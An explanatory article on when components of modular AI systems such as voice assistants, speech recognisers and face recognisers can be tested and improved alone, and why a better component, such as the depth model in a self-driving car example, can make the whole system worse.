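# Improving the components of a modular AI system one at a time

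## What does it mean to improve one part of an AI system on its own?

Many AI systems consist of separate parts that pass results to one another. For example, someone might ask a phone's voice assistant, "When does the last train to Leeds leave tonight?" A speech recogniser turns the sound into text. A language model, which is a program trained to continue and answer text, turns the question into a query for a search tool, and the tool returns a timetable. The language model then drafts a reply, and a speech synthesiser turns it into sound.

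Each of these four parts is a component, meaning a part of the system with its own inputs, outputs and job. The interface between two components is what passes between them and what the developers of each may assume about it. For example, the recogniser passes the language model a string of words, and the language model's developers may assume that the words are English, that the speaker has finished, and that most of the words are right. A component is upstream of those that use its output, which are downstream of it. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) draws such systems as graphs, with a model at each point and an arrow from each model to any model that uses its output.

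A downstream component can use only the information that its interface passes to it. ChatGPT's first Voice Mode chained three models, and the middle one, GPT-4, received only text. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* explains that GPT-4 therefore had no direct access to tone of voice, background noise or the presence of a second speaker. Improving GPT-4 alone would not have given it that access.

Engineers score the assistant at two levels. A component score measures one component on its own test. The usual component score for a speech recogniser is word error rate, which is the number of words it got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. A system score measures how well the whole assistant works, and here it might be the share of callers who get the right departure time. Suppose the recogniser outputs "leads" for "Leeds". That is one error in nine words, or 11%. Leaving out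 "the" would also give 11%, but it wouldn't affect the answer. The wrong station name may lead to a wrong answer, or the language model may work out the right station from the rest of the sentence, but the recogniser's score is the same either way.

A score for a whole system can be mistaken for a score for one component. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that the company's new voice model, GPT-Live-1, far outscored the previous one on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions. But GPT-Live-1 passes hard questions to a second model, and a footnote lists which version of GPT-5.5 was used for each setting, so the score measures the two models together.

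An isolated improvement is a change to one component that engineers develop and judge without running the rest of the system.

### Three meanings of "in isolation"

Working on a component "in isolation" can mean that engineers train it alone, that they test it alone, or that it is useful alone. Any of these can be true without the others.

Companies have many practical reasons to train components separately. Wu and colleagues mention models that belong to an outside cloud provider, models that need retraining every few hours alongside models that rarely change, training data in different data centres, and upstream models that thousands of others depend on. These reasons don't make a component useful by itself. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes an image-captioning system made of three models. A detector lists the objects that seem to be in the picture,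 a language model writes 500 candidate sentences using those words, and a ranker compares the candidates with the picture and picks one. The developers trained the language model on captions alone, and it never receives the image, so its 500 sentences are of no use by themselves. Testing it alone also reveals little, since an engineer can check that the sentences resemble captions but not that any of them is true.

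Developers can also test a function separately when they can't train it separately. GPT-Live-1 handles incoming and outgoing audio in a single model, so it has no separate speech recogniser to retrain. In its developer guide *Voice agents*, OpenAI still advises developers to test recognition across accents, names and numbers, and to score the clarity of the spoken output separately.

Usefulness alone doesn't guarantee either of the other two. If engineers tuned the assistant's language model jointly with its synthesiser, customers could still type questions to the model and get good answers. The model's usefulness wouldn't make it easy to test, either. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, point out that question-answering and customer-support products often depend on people to judge the output, because the task description leaves out context needed to judge it.

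Improving a component on its own depends above all on being able to test it on its own. If engineers can't tell from the component's own test whether the system gets better, they have to run the whole system to find out, however they trained the component.

### Specifications and replaceable parts

Software engineers have long relied on being able to work on one part of a program at a time. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, listed the benefits they hoped to get from dividing a program into modules, or cleanly separated parts. Separate groups could work with little communication, and a programmer could drastically change one module without changing the others.

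Parnas also showed that dividing a program into modules does not guarantee these benefits. He divided a small indexing program in two ways. The first division followed the steps of the processing: read the lines, shift the words, sort, print. Every module relied on the format in which lines were stored in memory, so changing that format meant changing every module. In the second division, one module held the stored lines and the others could reach the text only through a fixed set of functions, so the same change affected only that module. The components of a voice assistant also follow the order of processing, which is the division Parnas warned against, but they have the advantage of exchanging plain text, a much simpler interface than the table of packed characters in his example.

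A specification describes the output that a module must give for each input, which allows a programmer to work on that module alone. Stoica and colleagues distinguish a statement specification, which describes what the task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to check the result. "Solve x³ − x = 0" supplies both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. Precise specifications also make parts interchangeable, which they were not in the early car industry. A door from one Ford Model K would not fit another without adjustment.

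Kästner and colleagues use tax software to show how a specification helps. One module computes income, another computes deductions and a third writes the return. If the return is wrong, a programmer can find the faulty module by checking whether each one produced the right output for the inputs it received. Correcting a fault never makes the system less correct, although it may expose another fault that the first had hidden.

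A learned component usually has no such specification. Developers often use machine learning because nobody can write down the rules, so they supply examples instead. Unlike a tax calculation, which is right or wrong, a caption can be more or less good, and judges disagree about how good it is. Developers also expect a learned component to fail on some inputs, and they report its accuracy as a percentage. The accuracies of two components don't determine the accuracy of the system they form. Suppose a speech recogniser transcribes 95% of requests correctly, and a language model answers 95% of them correctly when it has a perfect transcript. Together they may handle anything from about 90% to about 95% of requests, depending on how often they fail on the same requests and how often the language model recovers from a bad transcript.

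Wu and colleagues note that learned models rarely behave like software modules because they lack a specification. Ordinary software differs only in degree. Kästner and colleagues concede that most real software has only informal or partial specifications, and that separately built features do conflict. In telephone systems, for example, call forwarding and call waiting each handled a call to a busy line differently. But a programmer can usually write the missing specification when a conflict arises. Some components of a voice assistant are much easier to specify than others. "Write down the words spoken" is nearly a specification, and the output can be checked against a human transcript, but "give a helpful answer" is far from a specification.

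### Nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon, who worked on both organisations and early artificial intelligence, gave a more general account of when parts can be treated separately. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagines a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

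Simon writes r_ij for the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large values form square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix of these rates, and every value outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. He calls a system with this structure nearly decomposable, because the interactions between its subsystems are "weak, but not negligible". In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

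A component score reduces everything that happens inside the recogniser to one number. That number is adequate if the recogniser affects the rest of the assistant only through the quantity the score measures. In a nearly decomposable assistant, engineers could work on the recogniser for months with only a rough summary of the other components.

Whether a system is nearly decomposable depends on how much the rest of it changes, or ought to change, when one component does. A narrow interface is not enough. The recogniser passes only a few words to the language model, yet one wrong word can change the entire reply. Simon thought near decomposability was common in nature but very rare among all imaginable systems, so an engineer cannot assume a system has it just because a diagram divides the system into four boxes.

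### Modular AI in 2026

Single large models have taken over many jobs that separate components once did, as in ChatGPT's voice feature. The feature originally chained three models, and users waited an average of 2.8 seconds for a reply with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. OpenAI then moved speech and reasoning into one model, but it still needed a turn detector, a tiny model that guessed when the user had finished speaking. Uberti and Malkani (2026) recall in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that an early guess cut the user off and a late one made the assistant feel slow. GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, has no turn detector in the audio path because its voice model can listen and speak at the same time.

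The same release divided the system again, this time into a voice model that keeps the conversation going and a second model to which it delegates search and harder reasoning. OpenAI said it would update the second model as newer ones came out. Outside developers can choose their own, which may be GPT-6 Astra or another company's model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. OpenAI still supports the old chain of recogniser, language model and synthesiser, and recommends it to developers who want to inspect the text between stages or replace each component independently.

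Researchers call such a combination a compound AI system. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, use the term for any system that performs an AI task with several interacting components, which would include the captioning system. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, require at least one large language model, connected to outside components such as document retrievers, tools or agents (models that plan and act in repeated steps). They write the system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C the set of other components and D the design that connects them. They also describe the spread of standard interfaces, such as the Model Context Protocol for linking models to tools and the Agent-to-Agent protocol for linking agents to one another. Such standards make components easier to connect but do less to specify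 them. Stoica and colleagues observe that a required output format mostly fixes the syntax of an answer and leaves its meaning open.

A single model that takes over several jobs can still handle them as separate steps internally. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared models that take in audio directly with chains that put a separate speech recogniser in front of the same language model. If a task depends only on the words spoken, both should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. On a test of sorting news stories into four topics, the speech model Ultravox and its matching chain picked the same wrong topic in 96% of the cases where both erred, compared with 33% expected by chance. Billa could also read words of the transcript from the model's internal states, and found that the model needed that information to do its tasks. Another model, Qwen2-Audio,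 matched its chain much less closely. All the models compared are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the result shows that a recogniser can persist inside a larger model, but not how often this happens in current ones.

Engineers who keep components separate still encounter failures that tests of individual components don't reveal. Uberti and Malkani describe a clean boundary in GPT-Live between the audio path and everything else, which lets developers change tools and policies without slowing the speech. Before launch, they ran the system silently on a share of real conversations. A supporting component reached its limit sooner than they had predicted from load tests, and requests piled up behind it. Long sessions, reconnections and ordinary hang-ups exposed other faults that short tests had rarely triggered.

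In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute sorted the qualities expected of AI systems in standards and earlier studies into 80 groups. They judged that developers can test 44 of the groups on a component alone, and that 10 make sense only for the whole system. These counts are expert judgement, and the team members agreed only moderately before discussing their differences. Of the 44 groups, 40 also carry requirements that come from the system, including response time. An engineer can time a recogniser on its own, but whether 300 milliseconds is fast enough depends on how long the language model, the search tool and the synthesiser take. Anyone who wants to improve the recogniser by itself therefore has to ask how far a component can be judged without the rest of the system.

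## Why could speech recognition and face recognition be developed alone?

Speech recognition and face recognition are the standard examples of components that were improved separately from the rest of a system. For decades, developers made recognisers more accurate without seeing most of the products that would use them. They could do this because they needed only recordings or photographs to measure their progress.

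### Word error rate

To score a speech recogniser, engineers need recordings, a human transcript of each one, and a rule for counting mistakes. A program lines up the recogniser's output with the transcript in whichever way needs the fewest corrections. Word error rate counts the wrong, missing and extra words, which engineers call substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). For a transcript of N words,

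word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose the recogniser turns the caller's question, "When does the last train to Leeds leave tonight?", into "when does last train to leads leave to night". It has deleted "the", substituted "leads" for "Leeds", and split "tonight" in two, which counts as one substitution and one insertion. That makes four errors in nine words, an error rate of 44%. Because insertions count, a recogniser that outputs many extra words can have an error rate above 100%.

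Most people wouldn't call "to night" a mistake. If the scoring program joined the two halves before counting, the error rate would drop to two in nine, or 22%. Engineers therefore tidy both texts first. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules behind a public ranking of speech recognisers: strip out punctuation, capitals and fillers such as "um", standardise spelling, and turn "zero" into "0". Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026), in *OpenWER*, wrote tidying rules for individual languages, added a step that detects compound words, and compared the results with those of common scoring software across 52 languages. Their error rates were up to 25 percentage points lower, entirely because of the scoring. Two published error rates are comparable only if the same scoring program produced both.

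### The classical recogniser

In the 1970s, Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM treated speech recognition as a problem of probability. Given a sound A, the recogniser should choose the word sequence W that is most probable, which means the one with the highest P(W given A). Nobody knew how to estimate that quantity directly, but Bayes' rule rewrites it as

P(W given A) = P(A given W) × P(W) / P(A).

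P(A) is the same for every candidate sentence, so it can't affect which one is most probable. The recogniser only has to find the W that maximises P(A given W) × P(W).

The acoustic model gives P(A given W), the probability of the sound A if someone had spoken the words W. The recogniser cuts the sound into slices about a hundredth of a second apart and describes each slice with a few dozen numbers. A pronunciation dictionary breaks each word into basic speech sounds, and the acoustic model stores the range of numbers that each speech sound tends to produce.

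The language model supplies P(W), the probability of the words before the audio is taken into account. For a long time, engineers usually estimated it by counting. To estimate the probability that "Leeds" follows "train to", they divided the number of times "train to Leeds" occurred in a large collection of text by the number of times "train to" did, with some adjustment for phrases that never occurred.

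"Leeds" and "leads" sound the same, so the acoustic model can't separate them and the language model has to decide. The two models can also disagree. On a noisy line, the acoustic model might give the sound a probability of 0.003 if the caller said "drain" and 0.002 if the caller said "train". If the language model gives "the last drain" a probability of 0.00001 and "the last train" 0.0004, the products are 0.00000003 and 0.0000008, and "train" wins easily. (These numbers are invented, and real ones are much smaller.)

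Engineers trained the acoustic and language models separately, on different data. The acoustic model needed recordings with transcripts, which were expensive. The language model needed only text, so a team could improve it by training it on a million newspaper articles, without new recordings. A team building a recogniser for doctors could train a new language model on medical notes and keep its acoustic model.

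Even here the separation was not perfect, because one setting of the recogniser always depended on both models. Bayes' rule justifies multiplying the two numbers if both are true probabilities, but neither model produced true probabilities. Acoustic models, for instance, were overconfident because they treated neighbouring slices of sound as more independent than they are. Engineers compensated by raising P(W) to a power, which they chose by running both models together on test recordings.

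Replacing one of the models could still bring large gains. In 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft put a deep neural network in the acoustic model and kept the recogniser's general design. On one set of recorded phone conversations, the word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. In 2016, another Microsoft team reported an error rate of 5.9% on a different set of calls, about the same as it measured for professional transcribers.

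On 27 March 2026, the leaderboard that Srivastav and colleagues describe covered 86 recognisers from 26 organisations. The lowest average error rate on short English clips was 5.42%, for Cohere Labs Transcribe. On longer recordings it was 7.32%, for ElevenLabs Scribe v2. The short clips range from audiobooks to business meetings, so comparing 5.42% with Microsoft's 5.9% doesn't show how much recognisers improved in ten years.

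Developers now usually train the parts of a speech recogniser together, but some parts are still trained separately first. Six of the ten most accurate systems on short English clips pass the processed sound to a large language model that had already been trained on text.

Buyers need to compare speech recognisers on more than one test. NVIDIA's Canary Qwen 2.5B had a lower error rate than OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 Turbo on short clips (5.63% against 7.83%), but a slightly higher one on long recordings (11.2% against 11.0%). Speed varies even more. On the same hardware, Cohere's model transcribed 525 seconds of audio per second, while NVIDIA's Parakeet CTC 1.1B transcribed 2,730 with an error rate of 7.40%. A company with a huge archive of calls might prefer Parakeet even though it is less accurate, and it can make that choice from published scores before it builds anything.

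### From a photograph to a similarity score

Face recognition has its own sequence of steps, which Grother (2026) describes in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has tested the technology for more than two decades. The software first detects the face in a photograph and aligns it so that the eyes and mouth are in roughly standard positions. A neural network then converts the face into a vector, a list of numbers that should be similar for two photographs of the same person and different for two people. Finally, the software compares two vectors and gives them a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold T, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person.

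Two rates measure how often this goes wrong. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold T. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that score below T. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes how to measure both by collecting pairs of photographs, running the algorithm on them, counting the scores on the wrong side of the threshold, and dividing by the number of pairs. For false matches, each pair should show two people of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity, since telling a young man from an old woman would be too easy.

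A higher threshold produces fewer false matches and more false non-matches, so an algorithm's false non-match rate means little without the corresponding false match rate. Published evaluations usually fix the false match rate, often at one in a million, and compare how often algorithms fail to match two images of the same person.

On that measure, the best results for visa photographs and police mugshots in August 2020 were between 0.25% and 0.35%, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. By March 2023, the best result on visa photographs was 0.06%, according to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:1 Verification*. NIST has since renamed the programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. In its March 2026 results, a newly entered algorithm from Iris ID failed to match 1.08% of pairs of border-crossing photographs, which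 are of lower quality than visa photographs. It ranked 112th among more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

NIST separately tests search, in which the software compares one photograph with a gallery of stored ones. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found. At that setting, one in a thousand searches for people who weren't in the gallery returned a false match.

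Grother illustrates the progress with two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, and one scored them so low that almost half of all pairs of different people would have reached the same score. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched the pictures with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. Most remaining errors come from very poor photographs, injuries, children's faces and long gaps between photographs. A 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, for example, missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the stored photograph was ten years old and showed them in their early teens.

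### Conditions for testing a component alone

Speech and face recognisers both have a stable interface. A speech recogniser takes in sound and outputs words, and a face recogniser takes in photographs and outputs a score. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* describes how developers submit algorithms as compiled programs that fit an interface NIST specifies. NIST can run these programs without knowing how they work, and a developer can rewrite all the code behind the interface.

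However, only the face recogniser as a whole has a stable interface, not each of its steps. One developer's comparison software generally can't use another developer's vectors. NIST notes that some developers score matches from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, and that the scale often changes between versions. A buyer who switches supplier therefore has to convert every stored photograph to a vector again and choose a new threshold, but doesn't have to redesign the border gate.

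People can also supply the correct answer. A transcriber can write down what a caller said without knowing why the caller wants to go to Leeds or what the assistant will do with the text. For faces, the answer often exists already, because a visa office records whose photograph it has taken. Such records contain mistakes, but these begin to matter only when the algorithms are very good. In a gallery of 12 million mugshots, Grother found that some apparent false matches were actually correct, because one person had been filed under two identities.

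Test data for both tasks can be collected without building the surrounding system, such as a voice assistant or an airport. In a 2018 report, NIST used more than 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people. NIST (2020) kept most of its test photographs away from developers so that they couldn't tune their algorithms to them. The speech leaderboard uses public recordings, so a model may have trained on some of them. It averages results over several collections, partly so that a suspiciously good result on one of them will stand out.

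For speech, this condition holds only approximately. When the recogniser gets a caller's question wrong, the caller will often repeat it more slowly and with exaggerated care. A better recogniser would receive less of this speech because it would make fewer mistakes. Still, most of a recogniser's input doesn't depend on its earlier output.

Finally, many buyers want the component itself. The same speech recogniser can serve dictation, subtitles and call centres, and the same face recogniser can serve phones, border gates and police forces. This makes it worthwhile for a company to make only that component. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) counted 451 developers in NIST's table of one-to-one results in October 2026. Companies also use their test scores in marketing. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), for example, put out a press release when it did well in NIST's search test in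 August.

NIST says its regular public tests helped improve the technology. NIST is not a neutral judge of its own programme, and much of the later gain came from deep neural networks, which researchers developed for images and speech in general. But buyers could see from the tests which developers had used those networks well. A component without many buyers could still have a good test, but one company would probably have to pay for all the data.

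### Searching ten million faces

Even when a component meets all these conditions, a buyer may not be able to tell from its score whether it is good enough. If a phone uses an algorithm with a false match rate of one in a million, a stranger who tries to unlock it has a one-in-a-million chance of getting in, because the phone makes one comparison.

Now suppose the police use the same algorithm, at the same threshold, to search a gallery of ten million faces for someone who isn't in it. The algorithm makes ten million comparisons, so the expected number of false matches is

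10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

The algorithm is exactly as accurate as it was on the phone, and a typical search returns about ten wrong people.

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the probability that such a search produces at least one false match. If F is the false match rate and N is the number of people in the gallery, each comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − F. All N of them avoid one with probability (1 − F)^N, treating the comparisons as independent. The probability of at least one false match is therefore

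1 − (1 − F)^N.

For ten million faces, the formula gives about 99.995%. When N × F is far below 1, the result is close to N × F, which is easier to calculate. Here N × F is 10, so it can't be the probability, but it is still the expected number of false matches.

A smaller gallery produces far fewer false alarms at the same false match rate. Grother imagines a casino that checks every visitor against photographs of 500 known cheats. An honest visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off an alarm. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the casino gets about five false alarms, which its staff could probably handle. The police would need an algorithm with a false match rate of one in ten billion to get only one false alarm in a thousand searches. They could raise the threshold to get closer to that rate, but the algorithm would then miss more of the people who are in the gallery.

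The calculation assumes that a search consists of separate one-to-one comparisons. NIST notes that most search algorithms work this way. A significant minority don't, and some of those adjust their scores to keep the false alarm rate roughly constant as the gallery grows. Only a test of search itself can measure how well these algorithms perform.

It also assumes that everyone has the same chance of a false match, which is often badly wrong. Grother tested a 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics at a threshold meant to produce about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. The rate was about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

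The effect of differences like that depends on who is in the gallery. In another of Grother's examples, the gallery holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is one in 100,000 within the smaller group, one in ten million within the larger, and zero between the two groups. If the police search for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the gallery, they should expect about 200 false matches for the smaller group and 8 for the larger. The developer can measure the false match rates, but only the buyer knows who is in the gallery and whom the system will search for.

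The harm from a false match depends on how the result is used. For aircraft boarding, the system acts on the result with little human involvement, so false matches have to be rare. In a police investigation, the software may have no threshold and return the eight most similar faces for someone to review. If the suspect isn't in the gallery, all eight are wrong. Wrong faces do no harm if the reviewer rejects them all, so Grother treats the algorithm and the reviewer as one system. The reviewer's accuracy depends on training, fatigue and the time allowed. Grother also cites the cases of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, whom police arrested after face searches wrongly matched them.

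The component score is still useful. A buyer who knows the false match rates and the gallery can estimate, before installing anything, how many false matches to expect. In that calculation, a few numbers describe how the component will be used, and the developer can keep improving the algorithm without knowing them. No comparably simple formula connects word error rate with how well an assistant understands its callers.

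### A component with no test of its own

Many components have no score to use in such a calculation. For example, a robot that delivers medicines in a hospital might have a planner that works out a sequence of steps but can't consider everything the robot knows about the building. A separate component chooses perhaps twenty facts out of several thousand to pass to the planner. The lift by the children's ward may be broken, the pharmacy may close at six, and someone may be mopping the east corridor. There is no score for how well the component chooses among facts like these.

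Whether a fact is worth including depends on the planner. The broken lift matters if the planner would otherwise send the robot there. If the planner always prefers the ramp, or checks the lifts itself before setting off, that fact takes up a place that another could have used. Choosing the right twenty facts therefore requires knowing what the planner will do with them, whereas a transcriber can write down the right words for any speech recogniser.

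The other conditions fail too. One planner might need a short list of facts and another a weight for every fact, so there is no standard interface. Test data are also a problem, because the facts that deserve attention halfway through a delivery depend on the plan so far. Engineers could save thousands of half-finished plans and test the component on those, but a new planner would produce different ones. A component that chooses facts for somebody else's planner would probably also have few customers.

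Engineers could ask people to mark the facts that seem relevant and score the component on how often its selections match theirs. A similar method works for document search because a person can often judge whether a document is about the subject of a query without knowing who will read it. The method works less well the more a fact's value depends on how the planner uses it. The engineers' only other option is to run the planner with different selections of facts and see which deliveries succeed, but the resulting score measures the component and that particular planner together.

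## Why can a better component make the whole system worse?

A self-defeating improvement is a change that raises a component's score on its own test but lowers the whole system's score. It can happen when other components depend on a feature of the old component that the test doesn't measure, and that feature is sometimes a mistake.

### Two small examples

Suppose the thermometer in a cold store reads 2 degrees too high, and the controller subtracts 2 from every reading to make up for it. When the store is at 5 degrees, the thermometer reads 7 and the controller acts on 5, so the system has no error even though the thermometer is off by 2 degrees.

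An engineer then installs an accurate thermometer. It reads 5, but the controller still subtracts 2 to correct for the old thermometer's error, so the system acts on 3. The system's error has risen from 0 to 2.

Suppose a thermometer reads 2 degrees too high and the system subtracts 2 degrees to compensate. Changing only one of these parts introduces an error. A new thermometer that reads only 1 degree too high gives the system an error of 1 degree, and keeping the old thermometer but removing the subtraction gives it an error of 2. An accurate thermometer with no subtraction would work perfectly, but the engineer has to change both parts at once to avoid making the system worse along the way.

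Suppose a company uses a classifier to sort invoices. The old classifier sorts 80% of them correctly and flags all its errors as doubtful. A slower fallback sorts the flagged invoices correctly, so the system gets 100% right. A new classifier sorts 90% correctly but flags none of its errors, so they never reach the fallback and the system gets 90% right.

Let a be the classifier's accuracy, f the share of its errors that it flags, and s the share of those that the fallback solves. If the classifier flags nothing else,

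system accuracy = a + (1 − a) × f × s.

For the old classifier this is 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 1, and for the new one it is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 × 1 = 0.9. The classifier's own score measures a but not f. If the old classifier had flagged only half its errors, the two systems would have tied.

The cold store is easy to repair, because the engineer can set the subtraction to zero. Retraining the fallback would not fix the invoice errors, because the fallback never receives the invoices that the new classifier gets wrong. The company would have to change the classifier again or add another check.

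### Where the extra error comes from

Under Wu and colleagues' stricter definition, an improvement is self-defeating only if the upstream model gets better on its own test and at least one downstream model gets worse even after engineers retrain it on the new output. The invoice classifier meets this definition, but the thermometer doesn't, because adjusting the controller removes the harm.

To find out where such losses come from, they split the system's error into parts. Take one upstream model and one downstream model, and consider four error rates for the final answer:

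- E_best is the lowest error rate that any system could achieve.
- E_any is the lowest that any downstream model could achieve using this upstream model's output.
- E_type is the lowest that a downstream model of the chosen type could achieve using that output. The type might be a linear classifier, which separates two groups with a straight line.
- E_trained is the error rate of the downstream model that the engineers actually trained.

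The system's avoidable error is then

E_trained − E_best = (E_any − E_best) + (E_type − E_any) + (E_trained − E_type).

The middle quantities cancel, so the equation is always true. Wu and colleagues call the three bracketed terms the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. None can be negative. If the system gets worse, at least one must have grown.

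Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Old upstream model | New upstream model |
|---|---|---|
| E_best | 2% | 2% |
| E_any | 6% | 4% |
| E_type | 7% | 9% |
| E_trained | 9% | 12% |

The new model's output is more useful in principle, and the upstream error falls from 4 points to 2. But the approximation error rises from 1 point to 5 and the estimation error from 2 to 3, so the system's error rate rises from 9% to 12%.

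The upstream error grows when the new output has lost information that the downstream model needed. This may happen because the upstream test penalises the wrong errors or focuses on the wrong cases. For example, an image model that has to tell cats from dogs could improve by giving all dogs nearly the same description. A downstream model that identifies breeds would then have less information to tell them apart, and retraining it would not bring that information back.

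The approximation error grows when the upstream model's output contains the information but the downstream model is too simple to use it. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an upstream model that places examples as points on a plane and a linear classifier that separates them into two groups. The improved model places the points closer to their true positions, where a straight line can't separate the two groups. The old model's errors had made the groups easier to separate with a line.

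The estimation error grows when a good enough downstream model exists but the engineers don't have enough data to find it. In another illustration, the downstream model can draw curved boundaries and has six training examples. Better upstream predictions require a more complicated curve, which six examples are too few to fit.

With two upstream models, the upstream error also includes what Wu and colleagues call the upstream compatibility error. The best version of one upstream model depends on what the other does, so improving one can make the other a worse match for it.

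Suppose models A, B and C each answer the same ten yes-or-no questions, and the system takes the majority answer. A is wrong on questions 1 to 3, B on 4 to 6, and C on 7 to 9. No two are wrong on the same question, so the system gets all ten right. A is then improved so that it is wrong only on questions 4 and 5. Its score rises from 70% to 80%, but A and B now outvote C on those two questions, and the system's score falls from 100% to 80%. A more sophisticated way of combining the answers wouldn't help if it used only the votes, because A and B are right on three of the five questions where they agree against C, so siding with them is still the best rule.

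### A better depth model for a self-driving car

Wu and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a system that a self-driving car might use. A depth model compares images from two cameras to estimate each point's disparity, which is how far the point shifts between the images. A fixed program converts the disparities into a three-dimensional cloud of points. Two detectors use the cloud and the images, one to find cars and the other to find pedestrians.

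Depth equals a camera constant divided by disparity, so a small error in disparity causes an error in depth that grows roughly with the square of the distance. The same disparity error causes about nine times as much depth error at 60 metres as at 20.

The researchers trained the old depth model to minimise errors in depth and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. The depth model's own test measured disparity, and on KITTI, a public collection of driving images, the average error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. All of the gain came from points within 20 metres, where the error fell from 1.32 to 1.21. The error rose from 1.11 to 1.20 between 20 and 40 metres, and from 1.12 to 1.20 beyond 40 metres.

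They retrained two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each depth model's output. The scores below are average precision for three-dimensional boxes, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

| Detector, retrained each time | Old depth model | New depth model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
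| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained only on nearby people | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained only on nearby people | 44.10 | 46.14 |

Car detection got about a point worse with both designs. Wu and colleagues think the upstream error is the likely cause, because most cars in the images are fairly far away, where the new depth model is less accurate. They didn't test this explanation separately. Better depth can help, since Point-RCNN scored 68.06 on cars when they gave it the correct disparities.

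The pedestrian result is stranger because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth model was more accurate, yet Point-RCNN's score fell by almost seven points. Frustum PointNet's score stayed about the same on this measure but fell from 50.49 to 48.29 when the researchers scored its boxes as seen from above. They suspected that the cause was distant pedestrians in the training data, whose shapes had become noisier. When they removed everyone beyond 20 metres from the training data, the new depth model helped both detectors.

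Ordinary retraining didn't repair either loss. Retraining on different data repaired the pedestrian loss, but somebody first had to work out what was wrong. Even then, Point-RCNN finished at 34.20, slightly below the 34.42 it had scored before the depth model was improved, while Frustum PointNet gained about three points overall. One pair of depth models can't show how common such losses are, but the system in this experiment wasn't exotic.

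### "Changing anything changes everything"

Components are entangled when the effect of changing one depends on the others. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, summed up their experience of this at Google as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If engineers change one input to a learned model, the best weights for all the other inputs may change too. The rule also applies to changes in training settings, the choice of data and nearly everything else.

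Suppose a model estimates a room's temperature from two thermometers with independent errors, and each thermometer has an average squared error of 1. The best estimate gives them equal weight and has an average squared error of 0.5. If the first thermometer is replaced with one that has an average squared error of 0.25, the best weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The second thermometer hasn't changed, but the model should now give it less weight.

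In this case the better thermometer helps even if nobody updates the weights. The error falls from 0.5 to about 0.31 with the old weights, and to 0.2 with updated ones. Entanglement means that an engineer can't work out the effect of a change from the changed component alone, but the effect may still be good.

Sculley and colleagues describe two habits that make bad effects more likely. One is to correct a model's output with another model. For example, a delivery company might have a model that predicts delivery times in Leeds. To save effort, it trains a small model that corrects those predictions for York, and then another that corrects the York predictions for Hull. Both corrections are fitted to the Leeds model's mistakes, so fixing those mistakes makes the corrections wrong. They call the end state an "improvement deadlock", in which improving any one model makes the system worse, as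 in the cold store, which had only two parts.

The other habit is to use a model's output without telling its owners. If a second team reads the Leeds predictions from a log file, the first team can't test its changes on the second team's system, because it doesn't know the system exists.

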